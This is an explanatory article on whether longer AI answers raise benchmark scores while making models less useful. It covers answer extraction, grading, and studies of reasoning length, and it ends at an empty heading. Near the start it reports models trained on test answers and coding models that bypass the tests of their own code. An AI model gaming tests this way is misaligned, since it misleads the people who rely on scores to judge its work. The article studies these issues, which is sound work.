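# Do longer AI answers raise benchmark scores while making models less useful?

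## What is claimed, and how a written answer becomes a score

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers and outside testers compare these models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers.

Models often work through a problem in steps before answering, and surround the answer with explanation, caveats, summaries and offers of more help. Many people suspect that this extra text raises benchmark scores, partly because graders reward it, while burdening the people who have to read it. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, the evaluation researcher Reiter (2025) complains more broadly that models can solve benchmarks in ways that do not predict how useful they are in practice, and that vendors who treat scores as marketing have little reason to investigate. Reiter's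 examples are cruder than extra length, and include models trained on the test answers and coding models that bypass the tests of their own code. A long answer involves no such cheating and may just be a good answer, so the suspicion is hard to judge as a whole.

### Four claims

It is easier to judge as four separate claims:

- The accuracy claim: writing more makes a model's answers more often correct.
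- The grading claim: graders give more credit to longer output of the same quality.
- The training claim: optimising models for scores and preferences makes them wordier.
- The usefulness claim: the extra text makes answers worse for the people who use them.

Any one of these claims can hold without the other three. Suppose a user's prompt gets a model to do a long division in hidden steps and reply with a single number. Writing more has made the number more likely to be right, but no grader has rewarded length, no training has taken place and the reader has nothing extra to read. If instead a grader favours the longer of two equally good essays, but nobody trains a model on the grader's verdicts and readers don't mind the extra length, only the grading claim is true.

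The training claim could be true by itself if early models left out details that people had asked for. Raters would then have good reason to prefer fuller answers, and training on their ratings would make replies longer by adding text that readers need. The usefulness claim could also be true by itself if, for example, a company instructed its chatbot to attach three paragraphs of legal disclaimer to every reply. Customers would scroll past them, and neither grading nor training would have caused the extra length.

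*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares two possible reasons why writing more might improve accuracy. The steps may help because of what they contain, or because every extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. In the second case, the content would matter much less.

On the training claim, leerob's blog post *Elongation* describes two ways training can lengthen output. First, if human raters pick the longer answer slightly more often, the model learns that longer answers earn more reward. Second, when training rewards only correct answers, a longer chain of steps gives the model a few more chances to reach the right one, so length grows even though nobody scores it. Either could explain a rise in length after training. The first looks like the grading claim applied to training, while the second depends on the accuracy claim.

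### The parts of an output

An output can contain hidden reasoning, visible reasoning text, a final answer and commentary. Reasoning text is the steps a model writes before it answers. Commentary is everything else in the visible reply, including explanations, caveats, summaries and offers of further help.

Hidden reasoning is ordinary text. The software developer Armin Ronacher, writing in August 2026, describes it as a scratchpad that models learn to fill before the final answer, with special markers between the two. Companies mostly hide it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, the reasoning comes in blocks before the reply, and customers see at most a summary written by a different model. Many Anthropic models return an empty block by default. OpenAI also hides reasoning tokens from programmers who use its models, and says the models may generate from a few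 hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. Both companies charge for these tokens as output.

Each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it, so text before the answer can change the answer. Commentary after the answer can raise a score only by influencing the grader, unless the model goes back and corrects itself.

Visible steps are harder to classify, because a model may have finished its work before it writes them. One example in Anthropic's documentation is a request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of the hidden reasoning goes through three divisions and reaches 21. The visible reply then starts over, with a heading and a statement of the method. The model already has the answer by then, so the visible steps explain it to the reader, even though they look like the work of finding it.

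Benchmarks normally score only the visible reply, not the hidden reasoning. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, stores the two separately, as UK AISI's *Reasoning* describes. Some scoring methods use only the final answer in the visible reply, while others use the whole reply. Users receive the whole visible reply but may stop reading before the end. Hidden reasoning gives them nothing more to read, but it adds to the waiting time and the financial cost of the reply.

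### From question to score

A benchmark question might ask when a 95-minute meeting ends if it starts at 10:45. The benchmark's author stores the correct answer, 12:20, as the target. A tester sends the model a prompt, which contains the question and usually some instructions about format, and the model returns an output. Answer extraction picks out the part of the output that counts as the answer. Marking gives that part a verdict, and averaging the verdicts across all questions gives the score.

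The way software extracts an answer can by itself determine whether a reply is marked correct. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes one option in which the prompt tells the model to finish with "ANSWER:" and its answer, and the software takes whatever follows that word. If the model leaves the word out, the reply counts as incorrect, even if it contains the correct answer.

There are three main kinds of marking:

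- A rule-based match compares the text with the target by a fixed rule, for instance that the reply must end with the target or must contain it somewhere.
- In a comparison, a judge (a person or another model) reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The share of comparisons a model wins is its win rate.
- In rubric marking, a grader goes through a list of criteria, each worth points, and awards points for those the reply meets.

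*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, a benchmark that scores a model by comparing its responses with those of a fixed baseline model. Both models respond to the same 805 instructions, and for each one a model judge gives a probability that the tested model's response is better. The average of those probabilities, times 100, is the win rate. The newer version adds length control, a statistical adjustment that estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long responses.

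A rubric combines many criteria, and its closest equivalent in Inspect is a single criterion. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes a set-up in which a model judge receives the question, the reply and a criterion, such as that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. The judge then returns a grade, with partial credit as an option.

Averaging is simple arithmetic for right-or-wrong marks. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* defines accuracy as the proportion of answers that are correct. If sᵢ is the mark for question i, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one and optionally 0.5 for a partly correct one, then over N scored questions

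accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

If testers put each question several times, Inspect by default averages the runs of each question first.

The score can change depending on which replies count toward N. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four replies. One is correct, one is incorrect, one hits an error in the scoring software, and one goes to a model judge whose verdict the software can't read. The reported accuracy is 1/2 because the last two aren't counted. A reply in the wrong format is still counted, as a zero. The formula doesn't include length, so a correct reply adds 1 whether it is five characters or five pages long.

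### One question, four answers

Here are four possible replies to the meeting question.

A. "12:20"

B. "10:45 + 60 min = 11:45; 11:45 + 35 min = 12:20"

C. "12:20", followed by 150 words on why meetings overrun, how to allow for time zones, and an offer to draft a calendar invitation.

Answer D discusses at length whether the 95 minutes include a coffee break. It gives 12:20 if they do and ends with 12:35 if they do not.

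The table shows how each could fare. The rubric, also invented, gives one point for the correct time and one for showing the sum.

| Reply | Must equal the target | Must end with the target | Must contain the target | Comparison by a judge | Rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, bare answer | correct | correct | correct | may lose to a fuller reply | 1 of 2 |
| B, short reasoning | incorrect | correct | correct | may win for the working | 2 of 2 |
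| C, long commentary | incorrect | incorrect | correct | may win for the advice, or for length alone | 1 of 2 |
| D, two candidates | incorrect | incorrect | correct | depends on how the judge treats hedging | 0 or 1 of 2 |

Replies A, B and C give the same correct answer, but only the most lenient rule gives them the same score. The strictest rule fails B for including a line of arithmetic, so marking doesn't always favour longer answers. The most lenient rule also passes D, which never settles on an answer, and would pass a reply that listed every minute of the day. D would also have passed the rule about endings if it had given its two times in the other order. If the prompt had asked for "ANSWER:", all four replies as written would score zero.

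Someone with another appointment at 12:30 wants A. B takes a second or two longer to read and lets them check the sum. C gives the time first, so it is less trouble than its length suggests, but the reader still has to work out that the rest doesn't matter before they can stop. D leaves the reader to answer the question themselves.

### Verbosity and usefulness

Verbosity is text beyond what the task or the reader needs. A long answer isn't verbose if its content is needed, so you can't tell from a word count whether an answer is verbose without some idea of how much would have been enough.

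Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, supply that idea for a narrow class of prompts. For each prompt they write a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. They then count the characters a model writes beyond it:

excess = max(0, L − B),

where L is the length of the reply and B the length of the minimal answer. With "12:20" as the minimal answer, reply B above has 46 characters against 5, an excess of 41. To somebody checking a timetable those 41 characters are the useful part. The measure makes sense only where a short answer plainly suffices, and Borisov and colleagues limit it to such cases: unclear messages that call for a brief request to clarify, questions with one short factual answer, and coding tasks that need a single line.

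Cutting words doesn't always help readers either, because the text can become too dense. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) hypothesize that training models to give right answers under length limits pushes them to pack information into fewer words than human readers would like. They give the phrase "reader-patience budget" as an example.

Usefulness is what an answer does for its user, and researchers can measure it by outcomes. These include whether the person succeeded at the task, such as turning up at the right time, fixing the program or filling in the form correctly. Researchers can also measure how long the task took, how many errors the person caught, including the model's own, and whether trust was warranted, meaning that people relied on the answer when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong. *NLG Evaluation*, a 2026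 paper on how researchers test text-generating systems, similarly defines a deployed system's real-world impact as a change in key performance indicators, the figures an organisation already tracks. It notes that researchers very rarely measure this impact.

Asking users which answer they like is much cheaper, but it measures something else. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Dubois and colleagues treat those votes as the best large-scale human evaluation available to the public, but caution that voters may go by surface features and miss things that are harder to judge, such as factual accuracy. Voters often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so a confident page of text can look better to them than a correct line. They also vote before anyone has acted on the answer. Preferences do carry information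 that timing doesn't capture, such as whether a reply was pleasant to read, and someone who likes an answer may come back for more, but the reply a person prefers won't necessarily save them time.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled experiments on models give the most direct evidence on the accuracy claim. A researcher can keep the questions the same, change how much the model writes before answering, and count the correct answers. This doesn't measure how the answers affect readers, and a result on arithmetic may not hold for legal advice or for a newer model.

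An auditor can test the grading claim by padding a reply and seeing whether its mark rises, or by marking the same stored replies under two different rules. Because the claim is about replies "of the same quality", somebody has to judge that the padding added nothing. An audit that finds a flaw in a marking method may not show how far the flaw has shifted a published ranking, because that depends on how much the ranked models' replies differ in length.

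Studies of training can trace growth in length to its cause by comparing a model's output before and after training, or under two different rewards. They require control over the training, which outsiders rarely have for the leading commercial models. Longer output after training is also not evidence that anyone was harmed.

Evidence that longer answers make models less useful has to come from people who use the models. Researchers can randomly assign participants to longer or shorter answers and measure their success, time and errors. But participants in these experiments usually work on set tasks with little at stake, and the model they used may be out of date by the time the results appear. Records from products and workplaces involve real tasks, but their value depends on how they were collected. An A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to random groups of users,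 can isolate the effect of length if the versions differ in nothing else. Comparing the months before and after a model's release doesn't isolate that effect, because the new model also differs from the old one in many other ways.

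## Experiments on how much reasoning text a model needs

Some experiments on whether longer answers raise accuracy compare answers with and without reasoning text. Others keep the reasoning the same and vary the number of words, or limit how much a model may write in total. The results conflict less than they seem to when each kind of experiment is considered separately.

### Why written steps can help

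Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing all the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but when each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can complete in one pass. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token becomes part of the input, so the model can build on that result in its next pass through the layers.

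Take 47 × 36. A model that answers at once has to work out the partial products and the carries inside its layers before it writes the first digit. A model that writes steps can produce:

47 × 30 = 1,410

47 × 6 = 282

1,410 + 282 = 1,692

By the third line, the model can read 1,410 and 282 from its own output and only has to add them. Many models can manage a product this small in one pass, partly because the two partial products don't depend on each other. A chain is harder because each step needs the result of the one before. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gives an example in which a variable called bec is 50, cad is twice bec minus 21, and the question asks for twice cad minus 29. The model has to find that cad is 79 before it can get the answer, 129. Each extra variable in the chain adds a step, and a long enough chain will need more steps than the model's layers can do in one pass.

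Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how the number of written steps affects which problems a transformer can solve. Earlier research had shown that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, a small class of roughly those problems that a very wide but shallow circuit can handle. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, transformers can solve only slightly more, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where so few steps would help. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and updates its state. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.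 The proof shows how a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, by writing t tokens.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result for transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision. A model's depth limits how many operations it can do one after another, but writing T steps raises that limit to T. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. A shallow model could learn one of them, modular addition, without writing any steps, because it is easy to do in parallel. The other three, such as repeatedly squaring a number, probably can't be done in parallel. On those, models without steps needed a huge number of layers or failed, while models with steps succeeded with only a few layers.

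These theorems describe what a transformer with ideal settings could compute, and a trained model may fall well short of that. Some also rest on unproved conjectures. Still, they explain why reasoning text could matter more for some questions than for others. They don't suggest that wordiness would help much, because a sentence that restates the question gives the model no new result to use.

### Answering with and without reasoning text

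Wei, Wang and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, described in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They began each prompt with eight solved examples, which showed either just the answers or the working too, and the models imitated the format they saw. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, Google's largest PaLM model scored 17.9% with answer-only examples and 56.9% with examples that included the working.

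They then changed the examples to find out why. In one variation, the model wrote dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. In another, it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from LaMDA, another Google model, on GSM8K and on two artificial tasks: joining the last letters of several words, and tracking whether a coin is heads up after a series of flips.

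| What the model wrote | GSM8K | Last letters | Coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 6.5 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

Reasoning placed after the answer did not improve accuracy, since it came too late to change the answer. The dots did not improve accuracy either, but they were a weak test of extra computation. There were fewer dots than there would have been tokens of reasoning, and the model had not been trained to use them. Wang and Reid cite later work in which models learned to benefit from meaningless filler on algorithmic tasks, but only with intensive training.

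Wei and colleagues also tried a terser style of working, writing "5\*4 = 20 new computers were added" instead of several short sentences. LaMDA scored 11.1% on GSM8K with the terse examples and 14.3% with the fuller ones, but did slightly better with the terse ones on three other sets of arithmetic problems. So even in 2022, a model needed some working but didn't reliably need much prose around it. Small models, though, wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they gave only an answer, and PaLM scored 94.1% on one-step problems with or without working.

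In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined which tasks benefit from writing out a chain of thought. They collected 110 papers from three 2024 conferences, with 1,218 comparisons between this method and answering directly. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

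Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from reasoning text came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Reasoning text made little difference on commonsense questions, such as where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. When they separated planning a solution from carrying it out, they found that the written steps helped mostly with the second, and that a model did better still when it wrote a plan and passed it to an outside solver. This fits the theory well, since a calculation has intermediate results to carry forward and the question about the cup has hardly any.

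Most of the models in these experiments wrote out steps only because a prompt told them to. Developers now train models to reason at length before they reply, and an instruction to think adds much less to such a model. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton business school, tested both kinds of model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 25 times per prompt. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, neither of which reasons at length by default. Among models that do, it raised accuracy by about 3 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

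o3-mini and o4-mini reasoned both with and without the instruction, so the comparison tested only whether a little more reasoning would help. Their small gains therefore don't show that reasoning text is useless to them. The instruction also made responses take 20% to 80% longer.

When Gemini 1.5 Pro reasoned step by step, the share of questions it answered correctly on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 percentage points, a drop that a single run could not have shown. Its reasoning varied between attempts and sometimes led it to a wrong answer on a question it could otherwise answer reliably. For someone who asks a question once, that loss of consistency may matter as much as the average score.

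On some tasks, reasoning text lowers even the average score. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate. Models did much worse with reasoning text on three of them, and results on the other three were mixed. The largest drop was 36.3 points, but it compares o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with GPT-4o, a separate model, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

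*BrainBench* (2026) found a similar split within commonsense questions. Extended thinking helped when the answer depended on a remark's social purpose rather than its literal meaning. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right and further reasoning led it to a wrong one.

### The same reasoning in more words

Outputs with and without reasoning text differ in both content and length. Wang and Reid tried to hold the content constant. In their first experiment, they asked 25 models the same questions many times and looked for pairs of outputs that followed the same plan, where one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A model judge read both outputs with the numbers masked and decided whether the plans matched. The experiment used the outputs as the model wrote them, without any rewriting.

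On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the longer outputs of 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate than the shorter ones, almost no difference. But a family of models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model gained 1.9 points from longer outputs. Some models without reasoning training also gained on the easier GSM8K problems, including Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points.

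Wang and Reid then looked at what the extra tokens contained. A second model labelled them without knowing which outputs were correct. Restatement and elaboration were no more common when the longer output won than when it lost. Checking, such as substituting a result back into the original equation, was more common when the longer output won. A longer output could therefore be better, but only if the model used the extra length to catch its own mistakes.

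This design leaves out cases where a model changes its plan, which matter for reasoning models. If a model's first approach fails and it starts again with another, the output gets longer but the plan also changes, so the comparison excludes the pair. Even if using more words for the same plan has almost no effect, trying more plans could still help a lot.

In the second experiment, Wang and Reid had models rewrite a piece of reasoning as a terse version and a wordy one with the same facts and operations. They masked the numbers, gave one version or the other to the model being tested, and had it complete "The answer is". Across eight benchmarks and four models, the wordy version typically scored 1 to 4 points higher. It scored higher in 25 of the 32 benchmark-model combinations under at least one of two methods of checking that the versions were equivalent.

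That count is generous, because the two methods agreed on a gain in only 12 of the 20 combinations where both applied, and many of the individual gains were too small to tell from chance. Masking the numbers probably also puts the terse version at a disadvantage, since it contains little else. When the researchers masked numbers more aggressively, the advantage of wordiness roughly tripled, as one would expect if masking left the terse text mostly blank. In ordinary use a model can see its own numbers, so even 1 to 4 points may be too high an estimate for numerical problems.

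A related test with six models padded the terse reasoning with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padded version, at about 119 words, changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points compared with the terse version alone. Fuller reasoning of about 139 words raised accuracy by 2 to 25 points, depending on the model. So outputs of similar length can differ greatly in how much they improve a model's accuracy.

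The same pattern turns up in models that answer questions about images. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the data company DatologyAI compared three kinds of small model on 20 benchmarks: its own models, which answered briefly; models that were wordy but didn't reason; and models from Alibaba's Qwen family, which wrote out long reasoning. Wordiness alone didn't improve accuracy on any type of task. Reasoning text did, though less often in the larger models. Among models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the reasoning models won on four of eight types of task. At 4 billion, they won on one and the brief models won on four.

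DatologyAI measured what the reasoning cost by dividing the computation spent on each answer by the share of answers that were correct:

cost per correct answer ≈ 2 × N × n / accuracy,

where N is the number of parameters and n is the average number of tokens in a reply. Its 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 30 tokens per reply and got 69.1% right. The comparable Qwen model wrote 1,284 and got 70.4%, at about 35 times the cost per correct answer.

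DatologyAI sells the method it used to prepare the training data for the brief models, so it has an interest in this result. The groups differ in their training as well as in how much they write. The lengths of the two 4-billion-parameter models' replies overlap so little that *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* could not compare them at equal length. The two models also got different questions right, so a short answer from one wasn't simply a compressed version of the other's reasoning, and replacing either model with the other would lose some correct answers.

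### Why long answers are so often wrong

Long answers are often wrong, even if the extra words themselves have little effect on accuracy. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) told 14 models to answer as concisely as possible and asked them questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long. They counted any reply over three tokens as verbose, and GPT-4 was verbose about half the time. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, concise replies scored 27.61 points higher than verbose ones. The scoring can't explain the gap, because it measured how much of the correct answer appeared in the reply, and a longer reply has more chances to include it.

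But the extra words may not have caused the errors. One question was whether the genus Dracula or the genus Pistacia has more species. The correct answer was "Dracula", but a model replied "Pistacia has more species". Shortening that reply to "Pistacia" would make it concise but still wrong. Zhang and colleagues also found that models were less certain when they gave verbose replies, on all five datasets. An uncertain model may list several candidates or avoid a direct answer, much as people do. In that case, the uncertainty causes the length. Length can still be a useful signal, and the researchers used it to decide when to pass a question on to another model.

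Question difficulty can produce the same correlation even when writing more helps. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right when it writes briefly and 95% when it writes at length, and that the figures for hard questions are 30% and 40%. If it writes briefly on 90 of 100 easy questions and at length on 90 of 100 hard ones, its short answers will be right 84% of the time and its long answers only 45.5%, because most of the long answers are to hard questions.

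Wang and Reid saw this in their data. For one small Qwen model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 across all outputs. When they compared only outputs that followed the same plan for the same question, the correlation almost disappeared.

The same caution applies to much of the research on "overthinking", which means reasoning for so long that it wastes effort or leads to a worse answer. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), an earlier study found that incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones on hard benchmarks, and switched between lines of thought far more often. A model stuck on a problem it can't solve would show the same pattern, whether or not the switching did any harm.

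There is better evidence that overthinking is real. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. One proposed explanation is that errors build up. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the model never corrects a mistake, a chain of 10 steps is right about 90% of the time and a chain of 100 steps about 37%. More steps help only if they make each step easier or catch earlier errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a finding that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable, presumably because a stronger model can do more in each step.

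Experiments that change how much a model reasons give stronger evidence than correlations alone. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people know or believe. Longer reasoning was associated with failure, and limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem. Some models also worked backwards from the multiple-choice options to justify one of them, and they did better when they had to reason before matching their answer to an option. The best results came from a moderate amount of reasoning that varied with the question.

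Reasoning can also replace more useful actions, such as running code or searching. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives examples from a system in which one model directs others and calls software tools. In one example, the directing model correctly called the tool for running code when thinking was off, but with thinking on it did the calculation in its own text and got it wrong. In another, it reasoned that an online document must be inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. These failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often thinking hurts such a system.

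### Telling a model to be brief

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) offers evidence that verbosity causes errors. Hakim gave 1,485 benchmark problems to 31 models and found 115 on which small models (up to 10 billion parameters) did better on average than large ones (70 billion or more). Hakim then compared ordinary prompts on those 115 problems with prompts that limited the length of the response, for example to 50 words for mathematics or 10 for reading comprehension. The limits raised the accuracy of four large models from 40.2% to 66.5%. Three small models, which scored 84.4% with ordinary prompts, lost 3.1 points.

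Hakim concludes that large models have abilities that their wordiness hides. On the selected problems from GSM8K and the science part of MMLU, the large models overtook the small ones once they had to be brief. On GSM8K, a 13.1-point lead for the small models became a 7.7-point lead for the large ones.

The gain is hard to interpret because Hakim chose problems that large models had done badly on. A model with a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly would fail about 40. If any change in the prompt's wording simply gave the model an independent new attempt, it would get about 24 of those 40 right when asked again in new words. Its score on them would rise from zero to 60% only because it had another try, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

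Hakim's models always chose the most likely next token, so an identical prompt would have given identical answers. But the brief prompt was a different prompt, so the problem remains. A third prompt, reworded but with no length limit, would be a good check. Another good check would be to apply the limit to the other 1,370 problems too, which would show how many right answers it makes wrong as well as how many wrong answers it corrects. If accuracy on those problems didn't change, a gain of 26 points on 115 problems would be about 2 points over the whole set.

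Regression probably doesn't explain the whole result. Hakim selected the same problems for the small models' success, so chance alone should have lowered their scores noticeably, but they fell by only 3.1 points. Hakim also reports that a third condition, which allowed no working at all, lowered accuracy for both groups, so some reasoning was still useful. Long-winded answers probably did cause some of the errors, though 26 points is too high an estimate of how many. Hakim calls the narrowing of the gap an upper bound because the large models were chosen partly for their tendency to overthink.

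The result also varied with the type of problem. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, supplied 34 of the 115 problems, more than any other benchmark. On BoolQ, the large models fell slightly further behind under the limit, from 23.5 points to 24.3. Hakim suggests that these questions require combining information from several sentences, and that 10 words are too few to do this. Short replies are also easier for software to mark, which could explain some of the improvement on other benchmarks.

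The models are also old. The large ones were two Llama models from Meta, a 67-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-32B, though the last two fall below Hakim's own threshold for a large model. All four date from before developers commonly trained models to reason at length and separate that reasoning from the reply. Telling a current model to keep its reply under 50 words may shorten only the text after the reasoning.

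### Effort settings, token limits and no reasoning at all

Many newer models have a setting for how much effort they spend on reasoning. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks, such as sorting a list or finding its median. OpenAI's GPT-5 and earlier reasoning models were no more accurate at high effort than at low. This shows that high effort can be wasted on easy questions, but the result may not apply to hard ones, because tasks this basic may leave little for extra effort to improve.

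The benchmark also includes several versions of Phi-4, a family of Microsoft models, with and without training to reason at length:

| Model | Correct | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 379 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 6,066 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 69.5% | 6,781 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.6% | 292 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.2% | 3,172 |

The full-sized reasoning versions wrote at least 16 times as much as plain Phi-4 and did worse, a result Srivastava and colleagues emphasize. But the small model improved by almost 16 points with reasoning, so the table supports the accuracy claim for the full-sized models and contradicts it for the small one. Perhaps the larger model could already do the calculations without writing out the steps, and the smaller one couldn't. Reasoning-plus also followed instructions less often than plain Phi-4 (89% of the time against 97%), so it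 may have lost some marks for format.

To rank the models, the researchers combined accuracy, A, with token efficiency, E, in an "Overthinking Score":

score = 2AE / (A + E).

Efficiency (E) runs from 0 for the wordiest result in the study to 1 for the briefest. A model with 90% accuracy and an efficiency of 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.18, while a model with 60% accuracy and an efficiency of 0.6 gets 0.60. The ranking is reasonable for a buyer who pays by the token, but it isn't evidence that length makes answers less accurate, because the formula lowers scores for length regardless of accuracy.

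Srivastava and colleagues also capped replies at 1,024 tokens, and accuracy among reasoning models fell from 72% to 44%. The Qwen3 models in that test normally wrote around 3,000 tokens per reply, so many of their replies must have been cut off before reaching an answer. A model told to use 50 words can choose a shorter way to answer, whereas a cap like this stops the reply partway.

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) found that models can do worse with shortened reasoning than with none. They measured how many tokens four models from late 2025 used without a limit, then allowed each only a fraction of that number. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 53% right with no explicit reasoning and 17% with reasoning limited to half its usual length. At a tenth of the usual length, Gemini 3 Flash got 17% with reasoning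 and 67% without. Grok 4.1 was the exception, still getting 83% right with a tenth of its usual tokens.

Su and colleagues suggest that an unfinished chain of reasoning misleads the model, which then has to guess from incomplete work. Many of the cut-off replies may also have contained no answer to mark. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but asking the model for a final answer at the cut-off would fix only the second problem. The samples also look small. All the AIME percentages fit a set of 30 problems, in which case DeepSeek's 53% and 17% would be 16 and 5 correct answers.

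The same study also tested these models, now about a year old, without written reasoning by telling them to give only the answer, with no length limit. On HMMT, a harder competition run by students at Harvard and MIT, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got only 3% to 10% of the problems right, while Gemini 3 Flash got 50%. The gap between Gemini and the others suggests that the need for written steps depends heavily on the model as well as the problem.

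## Audits of automatic answer extraction

Many of the accuracy figures in the previous section depend on automatic answer extraction, in which software uses a fixed rule to find the answer in a model's response. Extra text can change the score because it gives the software more places to find the right answer and more chances to pick up a wrong one. The rule doesn't take tone or apparent effort into account, as a human judge might.

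### How software finds an answer

Testers use a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters, to search the output for the phrase that the prompt specifies, such as "the answer is (X)". If the search finds nothing, the software may try looser patterns and eventually take the last number or letter in the text. If that also fails, the software scores the reply zero or enters a guess.

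MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, uses a sequence of this kind. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, set out its steps:

1. Look for "answer is" and then a letter from A to J, with or without brackets.
2. Look for "Answer:" and then a letter.
3. Take the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone as a word.
4. Pick an option at random.

Suppose the correct option is C and a model replies, "The answer is \*\*C\*\*. I can explain the other options if you like." Step 1 fails because the asterisks, which mark bold type, come between "is" and "C". Step 2 also finds nothing. Step 3 takes the last lone capital in the range, the word "I", and the software records option I as the model's answer.

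The model lost a mark because the asterisks used for bold type kept step 1 from finding C, and the closing offer then kept step 3 from finding it. Removing either the asterisks or the offer would have prevented the error.

Nowak and colleagues ran an adapted version of the pattern sequence on outputs from 13 models, capturing the text of the answer instead of its letter. For most models, the first pattern matched more than 95% of outputs, so few reached the later patterns. For two DeepSeek models, it matched only about 70% to 80%, mainly because of formatting slips such as missing spaces.

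Random guessing makes up for few of the marks lost when extraction fails. With ten options, a guess is right one time in ten. If 20 out of 100 replies are scored by a random guess, and 15 of those contain the right answer, guessing adds back about two marks, compared with the 15 lost.

### Three rules and three replies

A simpler question is how many pounds seven tickets cost at £12 each. The correct answer is 84. Here are three possible replies.

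Terse: "84"

The explained answer is "Seven tickets at £12 come to 7 × 12 = 84, so the answer is 84. An eighth ticket would bring it to 96."

Hedged: "The answer is 77 with a £1 group discount on each ticket, or 84 without it."

| Reply | Number after "the answer is" | Last number in the text | 84 appears anywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terse | incorrect | correct | correct |
| Explained | correct | incorrect | correct |
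| Hedged | incorrect | correct | correct |

The explained reply scores higher than the terse one under the first rule because it contains the three-word phrase. The rest of the explanation adds nothing to its score. Under the second rule, the explained reply scores lower because the remark about an eighth ticket changes the last number, which would otherwise have been 84.

The hedged reply is graded much like reply D in the meeting example. The most lenient rule passes it regardless of the order of its two prices, while each of the other two passes it only if the correct price is in the position that rule requires.

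### What a missed phrase costs

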